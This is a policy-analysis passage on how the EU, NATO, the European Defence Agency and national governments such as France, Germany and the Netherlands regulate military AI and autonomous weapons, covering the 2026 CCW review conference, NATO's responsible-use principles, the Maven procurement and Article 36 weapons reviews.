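Two days before the 2018 vote, High Representative Federica Mogherini told Parliament that autonomous weapons must remain under human control. According to EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, she intended to put the issue on the agenda of EU defence ministers and to keep consulting her Global Tech Panel, a group of outside experts. Her answer was sympathetic, but it did not produce the common position that members wanted before that November.

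Pribetich names Belgium, Austria, Germany, Spain and France among the EU countries that have supported a binding instrument. These countries may still disagree about what it should prohibit, since a government can favour a treaty to stop most autonomous weapons or to secure a narrow ban that leaves its own programmes alone. Other EU governments have doubted that special rules are needed, although they accepted the exclusion in the EDF Regulation.

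National parliaments have also begun to press for a joint approach. In May 2026 Pribetich and other French Socialists proposed a resolution supporting a binding treaty and a common European position, according to the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee. The European affairs committee adopted it on 17 June. Pribetich's report describes European participation so far as based mainly on national positions, which are sometimes scattered, and suggests that the EU organise an international conference of states that want to negotiate. The conference would not need all 27 governments to take part, but it could speak for the EU only if they all agreed.

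A common position would strengthen the EU in the talks, but its content would matter as much as having one. If the governments most sceptical of a treaty insisted on weak wording, Austria or Belgium might have more influence speaking alone. The forum works by consensus, so one objection can block agreement even if all 27 member states share a strong position.

### The review conference of November 2026

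The CCW's five-day review conference had to decide what would follow the experts' mandate. It ended early on 21 November 2026 after a night of negotiations. Nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on legally binding rules, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

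The parties agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years, but did not agree that it would be binding. Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", which would have suggested a treaty. "Instrument" can mean a protocol, but also a declaration or a set of guidelines. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American as well as Russian opposition. EU governments that want a treaty therefore also disagree with the United States, their most important ally.

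One diplomat from a country in favour of new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair. The parties now have a deadline and a drafting task, whereas the experts previously had a mandate to discuss. But the parties must still agree by consensus, and the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028. Those states can also accept an instrument on condition that it creates no new obligations, which may be the most likely way for the talks to succeed on time.

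The instrument's legal form will determine whether it changes anything in EU law. A protocol binding the member states would directly affect what the EDF's eligibility rules and the EU's arms-export criteria allow, and it could end EDF funding even for weapons that attack only objects. A political declaration would have no such effect, and EU governments that wanted it to bind their armies would have to write it into national law or military orders.

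## NATO's principles of responsible use and the European Defence Agency's guidance

In October 2021, NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy, a political declaration that commits NATO and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use for the AI they develop and consider for deployment. The principles apply to every type of AI, from software that schedules repairs to software that recommends targets. They do not prohibit any weapon or replace any existing legal obligation.

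The European Defence Agency (EDA) published a white paper in 2025 that is longer and more technical than NATO's principles. EU defence ministries approved it but do not have to follow it. Neither text gives an outside body the power to stop a government from buying or using an AI system.

### The six principles

The strategy does not divide the duties between designers and commanders, and the commanders' duties are mostly implied. In practice, designers and commanders have to do different things to follow each principle.

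| Principle | What it asks of a designer | What it asks of a commander |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Build a system that forces can use within national and international law | Use it only for tasks and attacks that the law allows |
| Responsibility and accountability | Develop it with appropriate care and make clear who answers for what | Exercise judgement and answer for the result |
| Explainability and traceability | Make the outputs understandable and document sources and methods | Understand the outputs well enough to question them |
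| Reliability | Define the intended uses and test the system for them throughout its life | Keep to those uses, or ask for new tests first |
| Governability | Build in ways to notice unintended effects and to disengage the system | Watch for such effects and act in time |
| Bias mitigation | Look for unintended bias in the data and the software | Watch for repeated errors about the same kind of person or object |

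Reliability is probably the most demanding of these principles for a designer, because it requires "explicit, well-defined use cases". If engineers tested recognition software on tanks in open country, a commander who uses it to identify trucks in a snowy forest has changed the use case, and the software has not passed a test for the new one. The requirement is harder to apply to general-purpose models. A language model that can summarise reports, write code and suggest targets has no single defined use, so someone has to decide which of its uses to test.

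Governability is the principle most closely related to loss of control. AI applications must work according to their intended functions and allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". They must also make it possible to detect and prevent unintended effects, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems" if a system does not behave as intended.

Detecting unintended behaviour matters as much as being able to stop it. If a reconnaissance drone's software starts to label tractors as armoured vehicles, nobody will intervene until a person or another system notices the errors, for example by comparing the labels with satellite images. Staff could then disengage the software, so that it stops sending labels to the people who choose targets, or deactivate the whole drone. The words "such as" also allow milder steps, like limiting the drone to a smaller area.

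The governability principle does not require a person to disengage or deactivate the system, so an automatic fail-safe might be enough. It also sets no time limit and does not require the switch to work when the radio link is down. The European Parliament's 2021 demand that a person be able to correct or halt military AI at any time was stricter on both points. Governability also covers only unintended behaviour, so it provides no grounds for switching off an autonomous weapon that works as designed.

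Three of NATO's six principles use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Governments with different views on autonomous weapons would have found the text harder to agree on without this flexibility. But it also allows two allies to give their operators very different amounts of control and both claim to comply.

### The Review Board and its certification standard

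In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers approved the creation of a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes toolkits and a certification standard, guides NATO's own bodies and gives allies a forum for sharing experience. Despite the board's name, the functions NATO lists for it do not include reviewing individual systems. The board must avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to the adoption of AI.

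Within NATO's headquarters and agencies, the people in charge of AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. They must also follow the certification standard once the board issues it. National armed forces can use the board's tools if they want to.

The planned certificate is a "process standard", which means it concerns how a team works. A team developing target recognition software might have to define the intended use, record where its training data came from and test the software before each release. The team could do all this and still produce software that makes too many mistakes for use in a city. The certificate would be worth having, since careful teams find more of their errors, but a commander could not treat it as proof of accuracy.

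The work has taken much longer than planned. The board began it in February 2023, and Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. The timeline includes new strategies and plans on quantum technology, biotechnology and communication networks, so it would probably include a finished AI standard too.

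### The 2024 revision

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024, largely in response to generative AI. Breaking Defense (2024) reported at the time that NATO had released only an official summary with few details. The summary keeps the six principles unchanged and focuses on how to test systems against them.

NATO wants an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The network would draw on the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, which had 182 centres in 28 countries by March 2024. But almost three years after adopting the principles, NATO acknowledged in the summary that it needed a better understanding of which testers, safety bodies and certification services existed.

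The revision also describes the safety concerns about emerging AI as "significant, particularly for military use", but calls it vital for NATO to use such technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. NATO can address the concerns and still adopt the technologies quickly if testing keeps up with purchases. In their 2025 Rapid Adoption Action Plan, allied leaders set a target of 24 months at most for armed forces to adopt and integrate new technological products, and gave allies shared advice on accepting risk. The certification standard has no comparable deadline.

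In March 2026 a NATO innovation range in Latvia started its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. Such a campaign can show whether a drone navigates as its maker promised, but it helps apply NATO's principles of responsible use only if the organisers also measure factors such as bias or the operator's ability to stop the machine.

### What NATO checked before it used Maven

NATO's best-known AI purchase is a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into a picture of the battlefield. The Defense Post's *NATO Finalizes Rapid Procurement of AI Warfighting Platform* lists targeting among the tasks it supports, so it is partly a decision-support system for attacks. DefenseScoop reported that NATO finalised the contract in March 2025, only six months after setting out the requirement.

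The system has since passed several checks. The *Annual Report 2025* of NCIA, the NATO agency that buys and runs the alliance's information technology, describes the first two in the table below. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), an announcement from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, describes the others.

| Date | Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
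| July 2025 | Acceptance test with headquarters staff | The software does what its users asked for |
| December 2025 | Interim operational capability | Staff can begin to use it in operations |
| June 2026 | Full technical operational capability | It meets all of the operational command's requirements |
| By August 2026 | Full security accreditation | It may run on NATO's classified network |

None of these amounts to certification under the principles. Security accreditation, for example, concerns whether a system protects secret information, not whether a label on a map is correct or whether an officer can tell why the software produced it. The command's requirements may include some of the principles, but NATO did not publish those requirements in its account of the milestone.

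In its 2021 strategy, NATO also promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. Neither NCIA nor SHAPE mentions one for Maven. NCIA reports only that it "advanced compliance" with the principles in 2025. It gives more detail about other management work, such as the ISO 9001 certificate it obtained for its risk management processes. NATO staff may well have completed a self-assessment of Maven without publishing it, but outsiders can't tell, even though one of the Review Board's stated aims is to build public trust.

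NATO tested the software in exercises, and SHAPE calls this testing extensive. According to Janes, technical reasons prevented NATO from formally testing Maven with other systems at its main interoperability exercise in 2025. In March 2026, when two major headquarters already had the software, a NATO vice admiral told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Such a remark is normal for a new tool, but it fits poorly with the NATO principle that uses should be well defined from the start.

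Maven can also run different AI models, including ones from Meta and the French company Mistral, and NATO plans to add more. Each new model may make different mistakes from the one it replaces. If the principles apply throughout a system's life, NATO should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, even though the interface looks the same.

### Who can switch it off, and whose rules apply

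Governability requires users to be able to stop a system. European governments have recently worried that a supplier or foreign government could stop it against their will. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that restrictions on its use of Starshield, an American military satellite service, had hampered its interceptor drones. In *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system as Europeans fear*, Gray (2026) quotes a Palantir executive's "categorical reassurance" that neither the company nor the US government can switch off customers' software.

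The executive also said that customers have full operational control, which governability requires. But this is a supplier's description of its own product, and an independent technical check would be more convincing. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. In April 2026 the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database. Palantir replied that customers decide whether its staff take part.

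Shared systems cause another problem that the principles do not solve. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes two allies that operate the same "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, but have different thresholds for allowing a lethal action. If the system proposes an attack faster than anyone can properly review it, it is unclear whose threshold applies and who is responsible for the result. NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility" but do not assign it to either ally.

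Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. One government might require two independent sources before an attack on a vehicle, while another accepts one. The software could then at least flag the conflict in advance. This would work well for rules that engineers can express as conditions, but less well for proportionality, because the civilian harm a commander may accept depends on the value of the particular attack.

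### NATO's research on meaningful human control

NATO's researchers have examined meaningful human control, a concept that the principles avoid. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* presents the conclusions of the research group HFM-330. The organisation released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group belonged to NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel, so it studied control mainly in terms of how people work with machines. The report is research and does not commit allies to anything.

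"Human systems integration" in the title is the engineering practice of planning staffing, training, procedures and displays together with the technology. The group used it to model how different methods of control interact. These methods include an approval button, and might also include a limit on where a drone can operate, training on the software's typical errors, or a test before each mission.

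The interaction between methods matters because one can make up for another or undermine it. For example, if a commander checks that a small area has no civilians and restricts an armed drone to it for twenty minutes, the drone may need less supervision during the flight. But an extra confirmation step can weaken supervision if it produces so many alerts that the operator approves them by habit. A review of only the final decision would miss both effects.

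Nordic Defence Sector, summarising NATO's press release, reports that the study recommends balancing human judgement with autonomy and finds that the need for effective control grows as systems become more autonomous. The study also finds broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary on future battlefields. The arguments over autonomous weapons in Geneva have shown that it is easier to agree on this phrase than on its meaning. The recommendation is sensible, but it leaves governments with the hard choice of how much human control to require, because a "balance" can justify one operator for each drone or one for fifty.

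JAPCC, a multinational centre that advises NATO on air power, is more specific in its AI handbook. It stresses human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop control for high-stakes uses, along with rigorous validation and conservative assumptions. It holds human commanders responsible for compliance with the law and NATO's principles. It also acknowledges that systems that keep adapting are hard to test and certify. Such a system may have changed between the test and the time a commander relies on it.

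### The EDA's white paper

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is closer to an engineering manual than NATO's principles are. EU defence ministries approved the 106-page text on 9 December 2024. It includes a taxonomy of AI and a legal chapter. The legal chapter is organised around use cases and scenarios, which is useful because the same recognition software raises different legal questions in a supply depot and in a targeting cell.

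An annex by the European Defence Agency divides trustworthiness into properties and gives definitions, metrics and reference standards for them. "Testability", for example, concerns how effectively and efficiently engineers can establish test criteria for a system, and its entry refers to EN IEC 62628, a standard on software dependability. Metrics for other properties include measuring delays, errors and deviations, deliberately introducing errors, and simulating attacks.

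A ministry could build a test from such an entry. For software that recognises vehicles, the ministry's engineers might cover part of each image, add false signals and count how often the label changes. They would still have to decide how many errors to accept, which depends on whether the label is used to route a supply convoy or target an artillery strike.

Some of the annex's sources come from civilian fields. For example, its entries on repeatability cite a paper about a decision-support tool for doctors. Repeatability is worth measuring in both medical and military settings, but a military test also has to include an enemy who studies the system and deliberately changes its inputs.

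The white paper's checks continue after a system enters service. In another annex, the European Defence Agency links hypothetical military uses to numbered requirements. In one use case, which concerns tactical decisions on a short timescale, the armed forces must keep the AI effective and up to date as conditions change, and the operator needs a clear view of the system's status that a person can interpret. These requirements make NATO's governability principle somewhat more concrete, since an operator who can't see that a model has degraded has no reason to disengage it.

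The white paper and the AI Act share much of their vocabulary. The Act requires high-risk civilian AI to be robust and accurate and to allow human oversight, and the agency's properties and use cases cover similar topics. A company that sells to both hospitals and armies could therefore reuse some of its tests and documents. A supplier that follows the standards officially recognised under the Act is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, but following a standard in the white paper only gives it evidence to show a customer.

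The ministries' approval did not make the white paper binding, and the European Defence Agency has no inspectors to check how they use it. The agency describes itself as a "trusted facilitator" in its *Annual Report 2025*. The guidance could still gain force through procurement contracts. According to the same report, the agency has completed a business case for loitering munitions, a step towards joint procurement. If the participating ministries copied the white paper's requirements on testing and operator displays into the contract, the manufacturer would have to meet them or risk losing the sale.

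### How the two compare

| | NATO's principles | EDA's white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI in defence, throughout its life | AI in European defence, with definitions, legal scenarios and use cases |
| Detail | Six short principles | 106 pages, with annexes on properties, toolkits and uses |
| Main users | Allied governments and NATO's own bodies | EU defence ministries and their engineers and suppliers |
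| Verification | Self-assessment within NATO; each ally decides for itself at home | No check by the agency; metrics that ministries can use in their own tests |
| Certification | Standard under development since 2023 | None |
| Effect of a breach | Political criticism | None, unless a contract includes the requirements |

The two texts are compatible, and a ministry could use NATO's principles to set its aims and the white paper to design its tests. The GLOBSEC US Foundation argues that the main risk is "unmanaged decoupling" of NATO's and the EU's work, more than competition between their approaches. This could happen even if their principles are similar. For example, if NATO and an EU ministry tested the same drone for robustness using different methods, its maker would have to pay for two sets of tests, and the armies might not trust each other's results.

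NATO's principles and the European Defence Agency's guidance are much weaker than the ethics review of European Defence Fund proposals, which allows the Commission to refuse funding. But they cover systems that never receive an EU grant, including those a ministry buys from the United States.

### EU members outside NATO

Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta have not joined NATO's commitment, but they participate in the European Defence Agency. The agency's white paper is therefore the more direct source of guidance for these four countries, and their ministries can use it without taking a position on NATO.

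EU states outside NATO can also use the alliance's work. NATO's revised AI strategy proposes cooperation with like-minded partner countries on adopting AI and reducing its risks. Austria, Ireland and Malta have long been NATO partners, while Cyprus's conflict with Turkey has kept it from becoming one. Small armed forces that buy finished products can ask the seller for any test results it has already prepared for a larger NATO customer.

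A state that has not accepted NATO's principles may still favour stricter rules. Austria, for example, has supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that would go much further than NATO's text. Practical problems are more likely when forces work together. If an Austrian unit on an EU mission received target information from a German system, the two armies would need a common rule on who checks that information. NATO's principles would not provide one, because Austria has not accepted them and they leave such details open anyway.

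### The change in American policy

American policy shaped NATO's principles from the start. Five of the six, including governability, have counterparts in the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Biden administration then produced practical tools for applying them. In late 2024, Breaking Defense reported that versions of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit were available or in preparation for other users, including foreign allies.

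The emphasis has since shifted towards faster adoption. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* quotes the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, under which the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI. ICDS reports that the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. It sees a cultural gap between American policy, which increasingly prioritises speed, and European policy, which concentrates on safe and accountable integration. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since NATO's European members also agreed to the 24-month target for adopting new products.

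The Pentagon has not abandoned its principles on paper. Tradewind AI's "AI Assurance" toolkit still has project teams assess themselves against the department's ethical principles. Tradewind AI describes it in almost the same words as the "Responsible AI" toolkit. Apart from the name, the main difference is that the Responsible AI description tells teams to look for "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the AI Assurance description mentions only "potential risks". European officials could still use much of the material, but they have less reason to assume that American programme managers will give ethics the same weight.

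The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over the safeguards on Anthropic's model, Claude. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, describes the dispute as a sign that accountability has come to be treated as an operational liability, and predicts similar conflicts elsewhere. One dispute is limited evidence for such a general claim, but it does show that a supplier's safeguards can conflict with a military customer's wishes. NATO's principles contain no procedure for settling such a conflict.

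No NATO body can find the United States in breach of the principles. A European ministry that relies on the principles when it buys American software therefore needs to write its own requirements into the contract, such as access to test results and a working way to disengage the system.

### Whether voluntary principles are enough

Supporters of voluntary principles can point to how quickly governments adopted and updated them. All of NATO's members endorsed the 2021 text, including states that oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and they revised the strategy less than three years later, after generative AI had changed the technology. A treaty would have taken longer to negotiate and would be harder to amend. Common principles may also help officers trust an ally's system, and officers will not use a system they distrust, even a good one.

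European armies that expect to face Russian drones have good reason for urgency. If certification takes two years and drone designs change every few months, a certified drone may be obsolete when it arrives. This is a good argument for quick tests that engineers can repeat after each update, but a weaker one for having no outside check, particularly on headquarters targeting software, which NATO expects to use for years.

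NCIA took Maven from funding approval to operational use in 18 months, which is fast for NATO, but there is no public sign that the alliance's voluntary principles affected the schedule. The purchase therefore does not show that such principles speed up adoption. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) favours closer integration of AI across the alliance but warns that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. That risk is a reason to check systems before headquarters come to depend on them.

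Critics object that nobody can enforce the principles, and the record since 2021 supports this objection. By the end of November 2026, the certification standard was nearly three years late, and nobody had faced any consequences. The alliance's most powerful member changed its priorities without having to leave the agreement. cep calls for internationally verifiable commitments instead. Such commitments would be difficult to verify for software that is classified and easy to change, and a binding rule that inspectors could not verify would also depend largely on self-assessment.

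NATO could do more without a treaty, at least for the systems it buys itself. It could publish a short summary of each self-assessment, leaving out sensitive details. Once it has finished the certification standard, it could also refuse to buy targeting software that has no certificate. National armies would remain free to set their own rules, but companies that wanted to sell to the alliance would have to show how their products met the principles.

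## National doctrines and legal reviews of new weapons

NATO leaves each ally to apply the alliance's principles at home, so most of the rules that soldiers and procurement officers follow are national. France and Germany both reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they define the term so narrowly that they can still buy weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review the legality of such a weapon before adopting it.

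### France: weapons that cannot change their own rules

In January 2020 the French armed forces minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, for its view of autonomous lethal weapons. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) divides these weapons into two classes.

The committee advised France not to use, make or export fully autonomous lethal weapons, which can change their own rules of operation and may therefore operate outside the framework their commanders set. Partially autonomous lethal weapons stay within that framework, and their commander can let them identify, classify and even attack targets within limits of time and space.

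Many weapons that are partially autonomous under the French definition are therefore autonomous under the usual one. The committee mentions the Phalanx, an American naval gun that detects, classifies and fires at incoming threats without human intervention once the crew has switched it on.

The committee rejected weapons that rewrite their own rules, partly for constitutional reasons: such a weapon would break the chain of command and take away the government's freedom to decide how to use its forces. The committee also saw no assurance that such a weapon would comply with humanitarian law, and considered it contrary to military ethics. Under the committee's position, a weapon may fire without a person approving each shot, provided it never exceeds what its commander authorised.

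The committee recommended fairly strict conditions for partially autonomous weapons. For each mission, the commander sets the target, the area, the duration and the rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission. One weapon must not assign another a task outside the original framework without approval. Machine learning should stay offline, so that a weapon does not learn new behaviour during a mission. Designers must also build in safeguards, because if only proper use separated these weapons from fully autonomous ones, the distinction would disappear as soon as someone misused them.

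The weakness of this approach is that software can make serious mistakes without changing its rules, for example when it operates on terrain missing from its training data. France classes weapons with such software as permitted and relies on safeguards and testing to catch the errors.

The opinion is non-binding advice. ActuIA, a French trade publication, reported at the time that the ministry would study it before responding. The ministry already condemned fully autonomous weapons, which it described in much the same terms as the committee. Later policy kept the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. In 2024 France told the UN that full autonomy contradicts the principle of sufficient human control, but that suitable policies throughout a weapon's life can preserve that control in partially autonomous systems.

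The committee returned to the subject in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), which covers all military AI. It recommended that commanders be able to adjust the level of automation to the situation, and that the ministry define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including programmers and the people who label training data. It approved of the AI Act's military exclusion but warned that the 257-page regulation could still hold back European industry and leave French forces with "AI developed by others".

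### Germany: control without interaction

In 2020 the German government told parliament that a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. In *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the newsroom CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) contrasts that statement with the looser wording of the defence ministry's new AI rules.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a German defence ministry (BMVg) policy that took effect on 9 April 2026, distinguishes human control from human interaction. People should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but the policy does not require their involvement in every use of a weapon. The ministry accepts less interaction in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

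The ministry gave Eckert two examples. Once a person has authorised it, a ship's defence system could fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. To rescue isolated soldiers, a weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction. The second example is more controversial because suppressive fire on land is usually aimed at places where people are. The ministry did not tell Eckert which steps of an attack a person must always take.

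The policy does set conditions, which Germany shares with France and which draw on a declaration both governments supported in Paris in February 2025. People must understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it. They must define its mission precisely, including the objective, types of target, duration and area. They must remain responsible for its use and for any violation of humanitarian law. An officer can meet all these conditions before launch, but would not meet them by sending a munition over a large area for several hours with a vague list of targets.

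The Paris commitments are political, and the policy is an internal document that the ministry can revise. It has some authority within the armed forces, where an AI system must pass a conformity check, which includes NATO's principles, and obtain approval before use. But the ministry also instructs staff to apply the rules without significantly restricting or delaying the use of AI.

The Bundeswehr (2026), Germany's armed forces, gives a simpler public message on its website, where it states that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI supporting them. This is compatible with the policy if the "important decision" is to launch a weapon within set limits, but many readers will assume that it also includes choosing each target.

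### Germany's loitering munitions

Germany began to buy AI-enabled loitering munitions shortly before the new policy took effect. In February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved initial orders worth about €540 million in total with two German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, puts the planned number of drones in the tens of thousands and names Rheinmetall as a possible third supplier.

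The Bundestag's budget committee capped each combat drone contract at €1 billion unless it gives new approval, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). DroneXL (2026) reports that the ministry must also account for future spending under the seven-year agreements. These conditions give parliament a say in how many drones the army buys, but they don't regulate how a drone selects a target.

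The munitions are for Germany's 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania. *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the brigade tested about 100 of them in November 2026 at a training area 20 kilometres from Belarus.

For now, a person supervises target detection and assignment. Wiegold (2026) explains in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that the software performs much of this work and the operator confirms or approves the steps. Jamming makes supervision difficult because the munition can continue without human influence if it loses contact during its final approach.

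How a munition behaves after losing contact with its operator matters more than the loss of contact. Suppose an operator has confirmed a particular tank as the target and the link fails ten seconds before impact. If the munition continues towards that tank, it is only completing an attack that a person chose. If it loses sight of the tank and looks for another one, the software has selected the new target, and the munition has become an autonomous weapon.

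Commentators disagree about whether the munitions are lawful, and both sides cite the same study. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), which the Bundestag's research service completed on 6 November, concerns autonomous lethal weapons in general. Monroy reads it as casting doubt on whether Germany can use its new munitions lawfully and keep its promise of human control. Wiegold considers the munitions comparatively unproblematic under the study's criteria. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich, who co-hosts a podcast with Wiegold, agrees, provided soldiers use them correctly.

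Wiegold's reading is closer to the text. The researchers conclude that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves, and they describe conditions under which a weapon could attack after losing contact:

- It attacks only a specific target that a person identified beforehand, rather than anything that fits a general profile.
- It can act alone only within a very small area and for a very short time.
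- When the time runs out or it leaves the area, it reliably switches itself off or returns to base.
- It behaves predictably if a sensor fails or conditions change.

But the study doesn't show that Helsing's or Stark's munitions meet these conditions. Whether they do depends on their software settings and on the orders their operators receive.

### What the two rejections cover

Germany's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is even narrower than France's. The weapon must be intended mainly to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. Applied to four hypothetical weapons, the two definitions give these results:

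| Weapon | Selects and attacks by itself | Rejected by France | Rejected by Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes | No | No |
| Munition that attacks any tank in an area its commander chose | Yes | No | No |
| Munition that attacks any soldier in such an area but does not learn | Yes | No, if it cannot leave its framework | No, because people set the limits and it does not learn |
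| Drone that hunts people, learns from each attack and rewrites its own rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no person has any influence |

The two rejections exclude little, as the third weapon shows. France and Germany could each develop it with national money without contradicting their definitions, though it would still have to pass a weapons review. Under the stricter reading of the European Defence Fund's rules, however, the EU could not fund its development if nobody could intervene during a strike.

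Armies may never want the fourth weapon, because commanders have little use for a weapon that does not follow orders. France and Germany give up almost nothing by rejecting it. Their rules for the other three, such as limits on area and duration, are more likely to affect what their armies do.

### The Netherlands, Austria and Poland

The Dutch approach resembles Germany's new policy but is older. In 2015 two Dutch advisory councils argued that people can exercise meaningful human control in the "wider loop" of an attack, when they programme the target characteristics and decide to deploy the weapon. The government accepted meaningful human control as its standard. As in Germany, this is policy rather than legislation, and the defence ministry and its commanders apply it. Both approaches have the limitation that a careful decision at launch may be out of date by the time the weapon finds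 something to attack.

Austria wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. This is the strictest of the positions, but it is foreign policy for Austrian diplomats in Geneva and New York. It does not specify how long an Austrian officer should examine a target that software recommends.

Poland has put more emphasis on existing law. In 2023 it joined the United States, the United Kingdom and four other countries in proposing international rules, based on current humanitarian law, for autonomous weapons. This approach regulates human control indirectly, by requiring people to exercise whatever control a particular weapon needs to be used lawfully. Each state applies this requirement itself, mainly through its weapons reviews and its commanders' orders.

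### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the Protocol or by any other international rule that binds that state. The duty also covers finished products, so if Germany buys a drone that another government has already reviewed, Germany must still reach its own conclusion.

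The result of a legal review can differ between countries because they have joined different treaties. Germany has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and Poland has not, so a drone that scatters bomblets would fail a German review but might pass a Polish one.

Reviewers usually ask three main questions:

| Question | Example of a weapon that fails | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule prohibit it? | A laser designed to blind people | Little so far, since no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class |
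| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | A bullet designed to make wounds worse for no military benefit | Little, since this mostly depends on the warhead |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | A long-range rocket that can barely be aimed at a city, let alone a barracks | A great deal, since recognition software may be what directs the weapon |

States also consider environmental damage, and some consider whether a weapon would offend the "dictates of public conscience", a phrase from older treaties that critics of autonomous weapons often cite.

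To answer these questions, lawyers need a technical description, test results, information about the weapon's effects on people and buildings, and an account of how the army intends to use it. For AI, they also need to know what data the developers used, how often the software is wrong in different conditions, and what it does when a sensor fails. Germany's policy should produce much of this evidence. The defence ministry (BMVg) requires documentation of each AI system's purpose, performance and limits of use. People not directly involved in development must validate the system using data not used for training.

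A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, a demand for changes or rejection. Conditional approval is likely to be the most useful result for military AI. For example, reviewers might allow a munition to search for tanks in open country but prohibit the same mode in towns.

Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret, because Article 36 does not require publication. In Germany, the defence ministry arranges the review, which is separate from the conformity check for AI. France reviews weapons at each stage of procurement under ministry procedures.

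No reliable count exists of how many EU countries have a standing review procedure, because Article 36 does not oblige them to report one. Besides France and Germany, those known to have one include Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. Sweden began its reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed. A country without a permanent committee may still review weapons case by case. Government publications usually describe the procedure but not the verdict on a particular weapon, so outsiders rarely learn whether reviewers have rejected any.

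### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

A weapon that passes its review can still be used unlawfully. Under the law of armed conflict, each attack must also comply with the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. These duties fall on people, but a designer's choices can make them easier or harder to fulfil.

AI most obviously helps with distinction. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces cites DeMAIA, a system for the crews of Griffon armoured vehicles, who struggle to watch six cameras at once. It detects people and equipment up to three kilometres away and marks them with a red rectangle. A crew that notices more of its surroundings is more likely to recognise who is a threat. But detecting a person does not establish that they may be attacked. A farmer can carry a rifle, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected even in full uniform.

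Proportionality is harder to automate. Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy a rocket launcher in an empty field, and ten minutes later a bus stops beside the launcher. Software may recognise the bus, but someone still has to judge whether destroying the launcher justifies the expected deaths. The answer may depend on whether the launcher is about to fire at a hospital or has broken down.

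A designer can avoid part of this problem with a simple rule, such as breaking off the attack if a civilian vehicle comes within 200 metres. Engineers can test that rule, and in many cases it would be more cautious than the law requires. But an enemy who discovers it could protect the launcher by parking buses nearby.

Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to choose means that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the attack would be disproportionate. Verification has to involve more than reading the software's label, such as checking a recommended building against a recent drone image. An officer who confirms the building because the screen shows "95%" may not have taken a precaution.

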